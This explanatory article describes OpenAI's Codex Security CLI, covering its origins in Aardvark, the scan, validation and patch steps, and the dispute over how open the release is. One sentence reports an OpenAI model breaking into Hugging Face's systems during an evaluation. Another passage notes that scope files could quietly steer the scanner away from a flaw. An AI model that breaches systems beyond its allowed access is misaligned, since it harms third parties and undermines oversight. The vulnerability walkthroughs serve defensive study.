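# OpenAI's open-source Codex Security CLI and its gated scanner

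## What OpenAI released in July 2026

OpenAI's Codex Security CLI searches source code for security flaws, tries to confirm the ones it suspects, and proposes repairs. People run this command-line interface (CLI) by typing commands in a terminal or calling it from a script. The program runs on the user's machine, but every scan relies on an AI model for its reasoning, and at launch the only models OpenAI officially supported ran on OpenAI's servers.

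OpenAI published the code on GitHub on 28 July 2026 without an announcement. It also put an installable package, @openai/codex-security, on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. Readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, found the repository and started running scans. OpenAI then posted on X: "Hacker News found it before we had a chance to share it here."

Michael, a team member who had co-founded the AI-testing company Promptfoo before OpenAI bought it, answered questions in the thread and told readers to expect the product to change quickly. Early complaints included sign-in failures, which OpenAI fixed in version 0.1.1. By August the package had reached version 0.1.14, according to *@openai/codex-security*, a page where the security company Socket reproduces the package's manual.

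The main objection came within a day, when The Next Web's *OpenAI ‘open-sourced’ its AI security scanner. The scanner is still locked up* (2026) described the release as "open wrapper, gated engine". The article said that anyone could read the command-line tool's code, but only customers OpenAI had approved could use the scanner behind it. The Next Web relied on another outlet, RuntimeWire, for the claim about restricted access.

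### The date of the release

OpenAI released the Codex Security CLI on 28 July, though published accounts disagree about the day. The OpenAI repository was already public on the 28th, and the identifier of the post on X encodes a time of 00:35 UTC on 29 July, which was still the evening of 28 July in the United States. Trilogy AI's *OpenAI Open-Sourced the Codex Security CLI* (2026) also implies 28 July, since it dates the package one day after a security guide that Trilogy AI published on 27 July. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source*, gives 29 July, but for version 0.1.1, which repaired the first release.

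OpenAI created the repository on 13 July and seems to have worked in it privately for two weeks before making it public. This fits Michael's remark on Hacker News that "we only just opened the repo".

About a week before the release, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. In *OpenAI新开源*, 一水 (2026) half-jokingly presented the release as a hurried attempt to rescue OpenAI's public image. A Hacker News commenter also found the timing suspicious, but decided it was probably incidental or opportunistic. The chronology supports the commenter's conclusion, since OpenAI had set up the repository before that week and the scanner inside it was older still. OpenAI may still have chosen the release date with the incident in mind.

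### Vulnerabilities, rules and false alarms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner never meant to allow, such as reading another customer's records or running commands on the server. The CLI's manual uses two common kinds as examples. The first is SQL injection, which can happen when a website pastes the text a visitor types into a search box into a database query. A visitor who types a fragment of the query language can change what the query does and perhaps obtain every record. The second is a missing authorisation check, such as a page that displays an invoice by its number without checking whether the invoice belongs to the person requesting it. A vulnerability reported in widely used software usually receives a CVE number, which identifies its entry in a public catalogue. The catalogue grew by over 40,000 entries in 2024.

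The traditional way to look for such flaws is static analysis, in which a tool checks code against fixed rules without running it. A rule for SQL injection might trace all outside text from where it enters the program through each assignment and function call, and raise an alarm if the text reaches a database query without first passing through a function known to make it harmless. The method is fast, needs little computing power, and gives the same result every time.

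It also produces both false alarms and missed flaws. If a team cleans its input with its own function, which the rule's author didn't know about, the rule flags safe code. The flaw in the invoice page is a missing line, so there is no suspicious pattern to match. Only someone who understands what invoices are for would know the line should be there.

Users complain most about false alarms. 一水 writes that traditional tools usually report many flaws, only a few of which attackers could exploit. Socket's copy of the CLI manual includes a command for dismissing a false alarm, with a typical sample reason: "The route already checks permissions."

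False alarms are a bigger problem because bugs are rare. *Introducing Aardvark*, OpenAI's announcement of the tool that Codex Security grew out of, reports that around 1.2% of commits (recorded changes to code) introduce bugs. At that rate, 12 of every 1,000 commits are bad and 988 are clean. A checker that catches all 12 but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones (a figure invented for this example) will raise about 49 false alarms, so about four in five of its warnings will be wrong. Most bugs are not security flaws, so a security checker faces even worse odds. Developers who see this ratio often enough stop reading the warnings, including the correct ones.

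An AI agent, by contrast, is a program in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out with ordinary software tools, reads the result and chooses again. On the invoice page, it could open the file that receives the request, follow the call into other files, notice that no code checks whether the visitor owns the invoice, then write and run a small test that asks for someone else's invoice. If the test returns the invoice, the agent has evidence of the flaw. OpenAI compared Aardvark's method to a human researcher's. Aardvark did not depend on fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input until it fails, or on software composition analysis, which compares a project's libraries with lists of known flaws.

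Security scanners that use AI agents can still produce noise. When OpenAI launched Codex Security in March 2026, it complained that most AI security tools "simply flag low-impact findings and false positives", and reported that open-source maintainers already received too many poor reports. OpenAI had a commercial interest in criticizing other tools, but its complaint also concedes that a model can misread code and produce poor findings. A model is also less consistent than a rule, and Trilogy AI points out that two runs of the same scanner can return different findings.

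### Where a scanner fits in a team's work

Programmers on a team rarely change the main version of their software directly. They edit a separate copy and then open a pull request, a proposal to merge the change, which colleagues can read and discuss. Continuous integration, or CI, is the set of automatic checks that run whenever someone submits a change. A server builds the software, runs its tests, and can block the merge if any check fails. A security scanner in CI can catch a flaw before it reaches users. A false alarm does more harm here than anywhere else, because it holds up a colleague who did nothing wrong.

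OpenAI released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, alter and redistribute it, including commercially, as long as they keep the notices and mark their changes. The licence covers the published files but does not oblige OpenAI to provide any service they communicate with, so it does not guarantee access to the remote model to which the program sends its hardest work.

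### From Aardvark to the command line

The scanner predates July 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it began as an internal tool that OpenAI used to analyse its own code. In October 2025, OpenAI announced it publicly as Aardvark, running on GPT-5, and invited selected partners into a private beta. The Decoder's *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security CLI to help developers find and fix vulnerabilities* describes Aardvark as an internal name, but it was also the product's public name for over four months.

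Aardvark worked on a connected repository. It first wrote a threat model describing what the system was for and what it had to protect. It then went through the project's history before inspecting each new commit. It tried to trigger suspected flaws in an isolated environment and attached a patch for a human to review.

On 6 March 2026 OpenAI renamed the tool Codex Security and built it into Codex, its coding agent. It released the new version as a "research preview", its term for a product still in development. Paying ChatGPT customers got it through the Codex website, with the first month free. Users could now edit the threat model, and if they changed the severity of a reported flaw, later scans could take the change into account. OpenAI said that false alarms had fallen by more than half during the beta.

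OpenAI next released a version for the programmer's own machine, as a plugin for Codex. The March preview was of the web service, although Vaughan links it to the plugin. The plugin existed by June, when OpenAI's *Codex Security plugin changelog* (2026) listed version 0.1.9. By then it could scan a repository or a folder, resume an interrupted scan, and export results in formats that other security tools accept. It could also check flaws reported by other scanners or outside researchers against the current code. The Next Web reported that Codex passed five million weekly users that month, so the plugin's potential audience was large.

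In July 2026, OpenAI released the CLI and, in the same package, a software development kit (SDK), a library that lets programmers start scans from their own TypeScript applications. Trilogy AI read the source and found that the package contains a copy of the plugin. The CLI instructs Codex to follow the plugin's written procedures and rejects any result that isn't labeled as produced by the plugin. Neither the CLI nor the SDK was a new scanner, but the release added ways to manage scans, such as a limit on estimated cost, a record of past scans, and a way to scan many repositories in one go.

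OpenAI also continued the cloud service. On 30 September 2026, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits* that OpenAI had expanded it into an always-on service that reviews GitHub commits and prepares fixes. Aardvark had inspected commits as they arrived since it began nearly a year earlier.

### Cloud, plugin and CLI

By the end of July, OpenAI offered Codex Security in several forms under the same name, and much of the confusion about the release comes from mixing them up. They differ mainly in where the code sits during a scan and in who or what starts the scan.

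| | Cloud service | Codex plugin | CLI and SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code under scan | A GitHub repository that the customer connects to Codex on the web | A repository or folder on the user's machine | A local copy, or a list of many repositories |
| What starts a scan | New commits, once someone has set the service up | A request in a Codex conversation | A typed command, a script, a CI job or another program |
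| Where the results go | OpenAI's web service | The user's machine | Files on the machine that ran the scan |
| Best suited to | Continuous watch over a project | One person who wants to question the findings | Repeated scans across an organisation |

The cloud service is the closest to the original Aardvark. On its documentation page, *Codex Security*, OpenAI contrasts the service with rule-based tools by stressing its use of "repo-specific context instead of generic signatures", and says that it tests likely flaws in an isolated environment before reporting them. OpenAI runs the scan, so the customer installs nothing.

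The plugin and the CLI leave that job to the user. A Hacker News reader asked why anyone would want the CLI when the plugin already worked from a terminal. Michael answered that the plugin was great for the repository a programmer is currently working in, while the CLI was for security work across many repositories over time. That work includes merging duplicate reports and keeping track of which alarms were false. 一水 concluded that an ordinary developer could stay with the plugin.

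A CLI scan is local in that it starts on the user's machine and leaves its files there, but it sends the relevant code to the model. Michael said that the tool is not an offline scanner and that companies that forbid source code to leave their premises should not run it on that code. By August, OpenAI had added support for models from some other providers, but those models also receive the code.

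In the dispute The Next Web began, nobody doubts that the code is public, but people disagree about its value. Some Hacker News readers thought little of it, and one called it a "(not so) fancy CLI wrapper" around a prompt and a set of instructions. Another said the real product was the machinery around the scanner. Michael thought people underrated the instructions, which the team had used billions of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to test.

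OpenAI's statements at launch did not agree on what users needed in order to run a scan. OpenAI's *Introducing the Open-Source Codex Security CLI*, a post on the company's forum, described the CLI and SDK as being in beta and said that they "require access". OpenAI's *Codex Security TypeScript SDK*, a documentation page, likewise separates the public code from the permission to run a scan. Yet Michael told Hacker News that an ordinary ChatGPT login or an API key (a paying developer's password for OpenAI's models) was enough to start a scan, and that registering with OpenAI's cybersecurity programme only helped if the model refused to continue. Either restriction, on starting a scan or on finishing one, could leave a user with all of the code and no results.

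## How a Codex Security scan finds, tests and fixes a flaw

A Codex Security scan follows instructions that OpenAI wrote mostly in plain English. The instructions are in text files called skills, each of which describes one kind of job for the model. OpenAI published 13 skills, three of which cover a whole scan: security-scan for a repository or folder, deep-security-scan for repeated scans of the same code, and security-diff-scan for a single change. Trilogy AI found in the source code that the CLI chooses among these three based on the target and the mode the user asks for.

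Other skills cover single steps. As of June 2026, OpenAI's documentation page *Run a Codex Security scan* divided a scan into five phases that run in order. Repair is a separate job that starts after a person accepts a finding.

| Step | Skill | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | threat-model | The code and any guidance from the user | An account of what to protect and from whom |
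| Discovery | finding-discovery | The code and the threat model | Candidates, meaning suspected flaws |
| Validation | validation | Candidates | A verdict on each, with evidence or a stated gap |
| Attack-path analysis | attack-path-analysis | Surviving candidates and the threat model | A severity, and a decision to report or drop |
| Finalisation | security-scan | Everything so far | A readable report and three data files |
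| Repair | fix-finding | One accepted finding | A patch, tests and a record of the checks |

OpenAI has since rearranged this sequence. In May 2026, its *security-scan* skill had the model run the four phase skills in order and warned, "Do not collapse the phases together." By November, according to the copy in skills.sh's *security-scan* (2026), the model ran one general audit while a parent agent mapped the repository's security boundaries, and then validated the findings once. Standard scans now do the work of each phase without opening the separate phase files. Some diff scans and single-step requests still use those files, which are the most detailed public account of what OpenAI wants from each phase.

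The invoice page with the missing ownership check, filled out here with invented code, shows what each step contributes. Suppose it belongs to a web service where small businesses store their invoices and download them as PDFs. The download code, in Python, reads:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>/download")
@login_required
def download_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = get_invoice(invoice_id)
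    return send_file(invoice.pdf_path)
```

The second line makes visitors sign in, but no line checks that the invoice they request is theirs. A bakery that has downloaded its own invoice, number 4821, can change the number in the web address to 4822 and receive a garage's invoice, including the garage's prices and bank details.

### Building the threat model

The model starts by reading the code and describing the system. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* says a useful description covers where outside input enters, the trust boundaries, the sensitive data and privileged actions, and the areas the team wants reviewed first. A trust boundary is a point where a request passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. OpenAI's sample description is four sentences long.

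For the invoice service, the most valuable sentence would be "Each business may read only its own invoices and those of clients that have invited it as their accountant." Security engineers call such a rule an invariant, because it must hold whatever a visitor does. Once the rule is written down, the model can find every route that returns an invoice and look for the code that enforces the rule.

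If this step fails, it is probably because the model guessed wrong about what the owners intended. The model drafts the threat model from the code, so if no route in the service checks ownership, it may conclude that customers are supposed to share invoices. The draft can also become outdated. Tessl's *threat-model*, a November 2026 copy of OpenAI's skill from a registry of skill files, lets the model reuse a stored draft only if it matches the repository and the exact version of the code. The scanner must leave a user-supplied threat model unchanged unless the user asks for a revision.

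### Choosing files and reading them

A large repository holds more code than a model can study closely at once. In August 2026, the skill in Tessl's *finding-discovery* handled this with two lists. A script put source files in the first list for ranking, and the second held the files for close review. Diff scans skipped the ranking and sent every changed file to close review. skills.sh's *finding-discovery* (2026), a copy from October, no longer has ranked lists for the diff scans that OpenAI's scan-management tools run, and it leaves standard and deep scans to separate prompts.

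Any way of choosing files can leave out one that contains a flaw. If the download code sat in a file of miscellaneous PDF helpers, a ranking might place it far below the sign-in code. Each scan therefore writes a coverage file, which lists what the model reviewed, excluded and put off. OpenAI advises users to read this file before the findings, since a scan that reviewed only half a repository and found nothing could have missed flaws in the other half.

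When the model reaches the download route, it follows the call into get_invoice and on to the database query. To record a candidate, it has to fill in a set of fields:

- **Source:** the attacker chooses the invoice number in the address.
- **Broken control:** nothing compares the invoice's owner with the visitor.
- **Closest apparent control:** the sign-in check, which establishes who the visitor is but not what the visitor may read.
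- **Impact:** any customer can read every other customer's invoices.

The "closest apparent control" field is useful because the model has to identify the defence a hurried reader would trust and explain why it doesn't work.

A fixed rule in a static analysis tool (SAST, or static application security testing) would probably pass this code, because the invoice number never reaches a sink, a dangerous operation such as a database query built from raw text. The framework accepts only whole numbers, the query can handle the number safely, and the page is meant to send a PDF. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) explains that an authorisation gap can exist without untrusted input reaching any single dangerous operation. A team could catch this flaw by writing its own rule that every invoice route must call an ownership check, but somebody would have to think of the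 rule first, and it would show only that the code calls the check.

It is harder to tell whether a check works, and OpenAI gives the example of a redirect. A program tests a web address against a list of permitted sites, decodes the special characters in it, then sends the visitor there. An attacker can write an address that passes the test in its encoded form but leads somewhere else once decoded. Express, a widely used web framework, had a flaw of this type, CVE-2024-29041. A rule can detect that the program tests the address, but finding the flaw requires noticing that the test comes before the decoding.

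The discovery skill contains dozens of similar warnings, some so specific that they seem to be lessons from earlier misses. In single sign-on systems, for instance, a program may receive a list of signed statements about a user, confirm that one of them is valid, and then act on whichever comes first. The skill tells the model to treat the line of code that picks the statement as the flaw until the model can show that the program used the same statement it checked.

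The skill also requires a separate entry for each opening. If the service has a second route that emails a copy of any invoice and has the same gap, the model should record two candidates, even though one repair may close both. It should leave out complaints about untidy code, rewordings of a flaw it has already recorded, and vague remarks that something needs more checking.

During discovery, OpenAI requires only that a candidate flaw be technically plausible, so some candidates will be wrong. Two later steps can still reject them, but no later step looks for flaws that discovery missed.

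### Trying to prove the flaw

Validation checks whether a candidate flaw is real. OpenAI's *validation*, in a copy from September 2026, has the model first write up to five criteria that the evidence must meet. For the invoice flaw, these might be that an ordinary customer can reach the route, that the route accepts another customer's number, that no other part of the system prevents this, and that the reply contains the other customer's data.

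The model then picks the strongest method that is realistic for the program. For a suspected crash, it tries to build a version with debugging information and feed it an input that crashes it. If the crash doesn't appear at once, it can run the program under a memory-error detector such as Valgrind. For other flaws, it can trace execution in a debugger, add a small test to the project's existing ones, or send a crafted request through the real interface. It falls back on reading the code when running it isn't feasible or would take more work than the flaw justifies.

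The model could start a local copy of the invoice service, create accounts for the bakery and the garage, sign in as the bakery and request the garage's invoice, 4822. If the server returns the PDF, no defence outside the five lines above, such as a database setting that hides other customers' rows, blocked the request. If the reply is "not found", something is protecting the invoice, and the model should identify it before dropping the candidate. The model should also request the bakery's own invoice, 4821, to check that the server isn't refusing every request.

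OpenAI describes more elaborate methods for flaws like the redirect. The model can extract the few lines that test and decode the address and run them on many generated inputs, a technique called fuzzing. It can also use a constraint solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions, to check whether any address passes the test and still leads to a forbidden site. OpenAI says on its help page that the product doesn't rely on fuzzing, which is consistent with this description if fuzzing is one tool the model may choose rather than the basis of the search.

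Each candidate flaw ends up with one of four labels: reportable, suppressed, not applicable, or deferred. The model must attach its evidence or state exactly what it couldn't prove.

Validation carries a risk because it can involve running the suspect code. The cloud service runs that code in an isolated environment. A CLI scan runs with the user's own permissions, under a profile that limits where it can write. The programs it starts can inherit passwords and keys from the user's session. OpenAI tells users to scan only repositories they trust and to start a scan with only the credentials it needs.

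### When the scanner cannot run the system

Many programs won't start on a laptop because they need a company's internal services, a cloud account or production data. OpenAI's help page describes validation as an attempt to reproduce a flaw before showing it to the user, but the scanner can report a flaw without ever running the program. For a large internal repository, the validation skill lets the model rely on the code, the existing tests and the deployment settings, provided it can name the source, the failed control, the sink and the impact. A missing service doesn't count as evidence that the code is safe.

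For the invoice flaw, a careful reading could establish that no code in the repository compares the owner with the visitor anywhere along the path. It couldn't establish any of the following:

- whether a gateway in front of the service, configured in some other repository, blocks the request
- whether the production database hides rows from other customers
- whether the company has switched this route on at all

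A successful test doesn't prove that customers are at risk, because the local copy of the database may lack a protection that the production one has. A test may also fail only because its data contained a single business, so there was no other business's invoice to steal. SiliconANGLE reported in March 2026 that the cloud service kept logs of suspected flaws that failed the sandbox test so that developers could look for real ones among them.

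OpenAI has the model base its confidence in a finding on the validation method and the evidence, regardless of how dangerous the type of flaw sounds. A missing authorisation check may have been reproduced with two accounts or only inferred from code, and users need to look at the validation method in each finding to tell which.

### From a flaw to a severity rating

A real flaw may be harmless if no attacker can reach it. In attack-path analysis, the model uses the threat model to work out who could exploit each surviving candidate, from where, and what they would gain. Tessl's *attack-path-analysis*, a November 2026 copy, requires the model to base this account on evidence in the repository, such as network settings and access rules. The model must then look for the best evidence against its account, for example that only administrators can open the page. The July version let the model go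 online when that would help confirm how a company had deployed the software, but the November version requires the user's express permission.

The severity rules appear in Kortix's July 2026 copy of *attack path analysis*. They discourage inflated ratings and state that "Critical DEMANDS attention". A flaw should be rated high or critical only if a major auditing firm would stake its reputation on that rating.

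The invoice flaw belongs to a class called IDOR (insecure direct object reference), in which a program hands over an object to anyone who supplies its number. Under the July rules its rating depends on how far the attacker gets:

- If any customer can read any other customer's invoices, the flaw crosses the boundary between tenants, the separate customers of a shared system, and can be critical.
- If employees can read only invoices from their own company that they weren't meant to see, it is more likely to be high.
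- If the page reveals only trivial details, such as the fact that an invoice exists, it should usually be neither.

After rating the flaw, the model applies a final policy step "mechanically", to avoid reconsidering the severity, and drops any candidate marked "ignore". The July rules still allow inconsistent ratings, because both the critical and high categories include writing files to places from which a computer runs programs, in nearly the same words.

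At this step, a model that can't tell whether a service faces the internet may overrate a flaw in an internal tool or underrate one in a public service. OpenAI instructs the model to leave such facts as unknown and lower the confidence, but not to drop a finding just because the repository contains no proof of public access.

The scan then assembles its report. At launch, some users also lost their results at this point because the model's safety restrictions stopped it from describing a vulnerability it had found, according to *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner*, a blog post from shortly after the release.

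### Writing the patch and testing it

The fix-finding skill starts from one accepted finding, and CLI users can run it with the patch command. OpenAI's *fix-finding*, in a copy from October 2026, ranks the aims of a repair. The model must first classify the code correctly as vulnerable, safe or unproven. Any patch must then remove the vulnerability completely and, after that, preserve legitimate behaviour. Passing the checks, following the project's conventions and keeping the patch small rank lower, and the model may not sacrifice a higher aim for a lower one.

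An obvious patch for the invoice route would compare the invoice's business with the visitor's and refuse access if they differ. This would stop the bakery, but it would also lock out the garage's accountant, who works for a different business and has permission to read the garage's invoices. It would also leave the email route open.

The skill has two safeguards against such a patch. Before the model edits anything, it starts a second agent that can read the code but not change it. This agent traces the flaw independently and looks for related routes and for legitimate uses that the fix must preserve. In the invoice service, it should find that the download and email routes both call get_invoice, and that accountants have access by invitation. The better repair changes that shared function to return an invoice only to the business that owns it or to an accountant the business has invited.

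After the patch is written, a fresh agent tries to get around it. This reviewer receives the finding, the repository, the permitted scope, the project's policy and the patch, but not the first agent's reasons or its claim that the tests passed, so it has to work out for itself what the patch should guarantee. The main agent checks each objection against the code before acting on it. The review has only one round.

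The model also adds a regression test, which stays in the project so that the flaw can't return unnoticed. For the invoice flaw it could be:

```python
def test_bakery_cannot_download_garage_invoice(client):
    sign_in(client, "bakery")
    response = client.get("/invoices/4822/download")
    assert response.status_code == 404
```

The last line checks for the web's "not found" code. The test fails on the old code, where the server sends the PDF with a success code, and passes on the repaired code. The earlier failure matters because a test that passes on both versions proves nothing about the patch. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* describes this before-and-after pattern as the aim where feasible, and has the workflow record a gap in the proof where no reliable test is possible. The model should also confirm that the bakery can still download invoice 4821, that the accountant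 can still open the garage's invoices, and that the email route now refuses strangers.

The job ends in one of three outcomes: fixed, no change needed, or blocked. "Blocked" means the model lacks a tool, evidence or a product decision it needs, such as whether accountants should keep access after a client leaves them. In static mode, the model only reads the code and must state that it ran no tests.

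OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings* explained in June 2026 that generating a patch in the desktop app does not change the user's files. The user reads the patch, applies it, asks for verification and closes the finding in separate steps. OpenAI's guides differed on how many findings to fix at once. The scan guide told users not to ask for every repair in one task, while the repair guide recommended a single automated run that fixes everything it finds in a code change.

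A patch can pass its test and still be wrong, because the same model may have written both. If the model had no information about the accountants, neither the patch nor the test will allow for them.

### Deep scans

A model may notice the invoice flaw in one run and overlook it in the next. A deep scan deals with this by repeating the search. In August 2026, OpenAI's default settings were four workers, each with up to three helper agents, so as many as 16 agents could work at once. Tessl's *deep-security-scan*, a copy from November, describes the procedure in use by then. Combined with the August settings, it works like this:

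1. A coordinator, which is part of the plugin, fixes the target and saves any notes the user has supplied.
2. It starts up to four workers, and each one carries out a complete standard scan independently of the others.
3. As scans finish, the coordinator keeps their validated findings and starts further runs.
4. It stops when four runs have found nothing new, when three runs in a row have ended in errors, after 40 runs in total, or after 96 hours.
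5. It merges the findings into one set, and the plugin checks the data files, seals them against later changes and produces a single report.

In the November skill, the default and maximum time limits are both still 96 hours. At the deadline, the coordinator cancels unfinished scans and keeps the completed ones, with about an hour in reserve for combining the results. Users can lower every limit, and the manual's example uses two workers, ten runs and an hour and a half.

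Earlier deep scans repeated only the discovery step, then pooled the candidates and validated them. By October, each worker was performing a full audit, as skills.sh's *deep-security-scan* (2026) shows. The coordinator therefore now merges findings that a worker has already tested, but several workers may each spend time reproducing the same flaw.

Repeated runs make a scan less likely to miss a flaw. Suppose, as an invented example, that a single run has a one-in-five chance of noticing the invoice flaw, and so misses it 80% of the time. Ten independent runs would all miss it only about 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). The stopping rule can end the scan sooner, though. If the first run finds some other flaw and the next four find nothing new, the scan stops after five runs, and there is about a one-in-three chance that all five missed the invoice flaw. Real scans probably miss flaws more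 often than these figures suggest, because copies of the same model tend to overlook the same things.

The coordinator can also make mistakes when merging reports. One worker may report "missing ownership check in download" and another "customers can read each other's invoices", though both describe the same flaw. If the coordinator doesn't merge them, the user gets duplicates, and the scan takes longer to stop because each duplicate looks like a new finding. But merging too readily may hide the separate gap in the email route under the same entry.

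Deep scans work on repositories and folders but not on individual code changes. OpenAI recommends running a standard scan first.

### How users steer a scan

Users can correct the scanner's description of their system in several ways. In the cloud service, they can edit the generated threat model, which OpenAI also calls the project overview. OpenAI recommends trying this first when findings are in the wrong places or miss the areas a team cares about. Edits affect later scans but don't revise existing reports.

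For local scans, teams can keep the same knowledge next to the code. According to skills.sh's *define-security-policy* (2026), a SECURITY.md file can describe the system's boundaries, the guarantees the code must keep, and which problems the scanner should report or ignore. Different folders can have their own SECURITY.md files. A sufficiently specific AGENTS.md, the file where many projects keep instructions for coding agents, can be used in place of the threat model.

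The scanner treats these files as information about the project and doesn't let them change its procedure, which gives some protection against an instruction to skip a folder. The protection can't be complete, because the files legitimately define what is out of scope. Someone who adds the line "invoice downloads are public by design" may hide the invoice flaw without giving any instruction. Teams should review changes to these files as carefully as changes to code.

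The CLI also accepts supporting documents, including PDF and Word files, through its knowledge-base option, and extra instructions in a text file. Specific rules help most. *How to scan your code with the Codex Security CLI*, a practical guide, contrasts the useless request to "find security bugs" with the rule that the program must verify the signature of every purchase notification before acting on it. During a deep scan, users can revise their notes while the workers are running, but the workers keep using the version they started with.

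Finally, users can mark a finding as a false positive and give a reason, which the next scan checks against the current code. Suppose the team repairs the download route, a later scan flags it anyway, and a developer dismisses the finding because get_invoice already checks ownership. If someone then rewrites get_invoice and drops the check, the reason no longer holds, and the model should report the flaw again.

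## What the published code contains and what OpenAI still hosts

OpenAI has published the skills, which are text, and the programs that manage a scan on the user's machine, but not the models that follow the skills. A language model's abilities come from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Codex Security uses GPT-5.6 models by default, and OpenAI sells access to these models without releasing their weights.

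### The parts of the package

Trilogy AI found that the repository mainly contains the client code, a copy of the plugin, schemas (formal descriptions of what each data file must contain), Python helper scripts, and a "workbench" that keeps track of scans. According to OpenAI, as of August 2026 the installed package also included a matching copy of the Codex runtime. The runtime is the program that acts for the model on the user's computer, such as by opening a file or running a test.

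| Part | In the public package? | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| CLI and SDK | Yes | User's machine |
| Plugin, including the skills | Yes | User's machine, which sends the text to a model |
| Schemas for the data files | Yes | User's machine |
| Workbench and scan history | Yes; each user's history stays private | User's machine |
| Weights of OpenAI's models | No | OpenAI's servers, or a cloud provider's |
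| Decisions about who gets sensitive security help | No | OpenAI |
| Codex Security cloud service | No | OpenAI |

A scan of the invoice service would use these parts as follows:

1. The CLI checks the target folder, the settings and the place for the results. A dry run stops here, without contacting the network.
2. The SDK writes a prompt that names the skill to use, then starts Codex with a private configuration.
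3. Codex sends the prompt to the hosted model. The model asks for a file, and Codex reads it from the disk and sends back the text. They repeat this with more files and commands until the audit is finished.
4. The local software checks the data files against the schemas, seals them and writes the report.
5. The workbench records the scan in a database file on the user's disk.

Only the third step needs a model. A company that lost access to every model could still list its old scans, read the findings, and export them as a spreadsheet or as SARIF, a standard format for exchanging scan results. It couldn't run a new scan, and it might not be able to match a new report with an old one, because that can require an extra model call.

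The main instructions for workers in a standard or deep scan are in core-scan.md, a longer file kept with the plugin's shared reference files rather than among the 13 skill files. Workers in both scans follow it, according to copies of the deep-scan skill on skills.sh and the standard-scan skill on mcpservers.org, both directories of skill files. The deep-scan skill also requires a "Codex Security plugin server". This seems to be a local process that gives the model functions such as saving a draft report, since the plugin's scripts folder contains the program that launches a helper of this kind.

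OpenAI publishes the data formats, but they are not yet stable. It warned in August that the interface could change between minor versions until 1.0. Promptfoo's *OpenAI Codex Security SDK*, a guide to running scans from Promptfoo's testing tool, covers SDK versions 0.2 to 0.8. Up to version 0.7, the SDK reported how completely a scan had covered the files. Version 0.8 lists excluded paths instead, and users have to check the scan's status, warnings, scope and limitations, so a script that waits for the word "complete" would need rewriting.

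### What the licence lets users do

Apache 2.0 grants permanent rights to each version OpenAI has released under it, even if OpenAI puts later versions under stricter terms. The licence also covers any OpenAI patents that the published code would otherwise infringe, but a user who files a patent suit over the code loses that protection. The licence doesn't grant the right to sell a modified version under OpenAI's name.

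These rights have practical value because the product changes quickly. By 2 December, OpenAI had removed the local `serve` command and a browser dashboard. A team that relied on them can keep the older version or copy the removed code into its own version, but it would then have to maintain that code itself.

Users can replace the plugin without changing the rest of the program. The CLI's plugin-path option accepts a folder or a ZIP file, and the SDK has an equivalent setting. If the invoice company wanted every flaw that exposes one customer's data to another to count as critical, it could copy the plugin, change the severity rules, and direct the CLI to the copy. For standard scans, it would have to change core-scan.md. Changing only the attack-path-analysis skill would probably have no effect on them, because by November standard scans no longer opened the separate phase skills.

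A replacement plugin must also keep the name codex-security-plugin in its results, because the program rejects any other producer. This check establishes that the file follows the expected format. Vaughan writes that the check and the version number together let other tools verify where a result came from, but a plugin with rewritten rules can use the same name, which is fixed in the public code. A reader who needs to know which instructions produced a finding also needs a record of the exact copy of the plugin.

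In August, the CLI rejected settings overrides that would load other plugins or replace its baseline file permissions. Anyone can change these rules by editing the source in a fork, a separately maintained copy of the project, but whoever maintains the fork takes on the risk.

The July release changed access to the instructions less than it seemed to, because OpenAI had already put the skills in a general repository of Codex plugins. A copy of the scan skill was public in May on verified-skill.com, a third such directory.

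### Whether OpenAI kept the scanner

Mitch Ashley, who leads software development research at the analyst firm Futurum Group, said OpenAI "open-sourced the client and kept the scanner". He called the release "distribution, not openness". In his account, companies add the public CLI to their automatic checks, while OpenAI keeps the model, the triage logic and the billing relationship on the hosted side.

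He is right about the model. Nothing in the package would let a user run GPT-5.6 at home.

OpenAI has published its written rules for triage, which means deciding which suspected flaws are real, how serious they are, and which to report. *Security Attack Path Analysis*, a copy of the relevant skill that was public by 31 May 2026, has the model calibrate a finding's severity and make "a final reportability decision". Tessl listed the same skill on 29 July, inside the plugin's folder. OpenAI's repository also contains a skill called triage-finding, for examining existing reports. The code that stores dismissed findings and the reasons for dismissing them is also local.

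Ashley has a better case if "triage logic" means the judgement needed to apply those rules. A rule can rate a leak between customers as critical, but applying it requires recognising that get_invoice never checks the owner and that an invited accountant is a legitimate visitor. In a scan, the model makes these judgements, and two models with identical rules could reach different verdicts. The published text therefore shows what OpenAI asks a model to do, but not how reliably a model does it. The cloud service is also a separate product that runs on OpenAI's machines, and it may not sort findings in exactly the same way as the CLI.

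At launch, OpenAI handled billing, and users either signed in with ChatGPT or paid through an OpenAI API key. Within weeks, they could pay another provider instead.

Trilogy AI's reading of the source code indicates that the client and workflow are open, while the model runs elsewhere. Trilogy AI found a program that gives published instructions to Codex and calls a model. Vaughan's description of the hosted part as a "backend analysis service" is less precise and could suggest that a second, hidden scanner receives the code. Trilogy AI took OpenAI's phrase "the same scanner as the plugin" to mean the same skills, instructions and output rules. It did not measure whether the CLI and the plugin were equally accurate.

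OpenAI published the workflow for running a scan but kept the model that the scan needs. Ashley's word "distribution" fits the default settings, which send every scan to an OpenAI model. His denial that the tool is open goes too far, because users can read, change and republish the workflow. In July, however, they had no supported way to run it without OpenAI.

### Running scans on other providers' models

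Vaughan's account of version 0.1.1, from 31 July, describes a scanner that runs on hosted OpenAI models and offers three ways to sign in, all through OpenAI. The manual for version 0.1.14, from 16 August, adds three other providers. OpenAI therefore introduced the documented option to use other providers between those two versions, and the repository's instructions still included it on 2 December.

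To switch providers, a user gives the CLI the new provider's name, a model name and the provider's key. The three providers reduce dependence on OpenAI to different degrees, as the examples in the August manual show.

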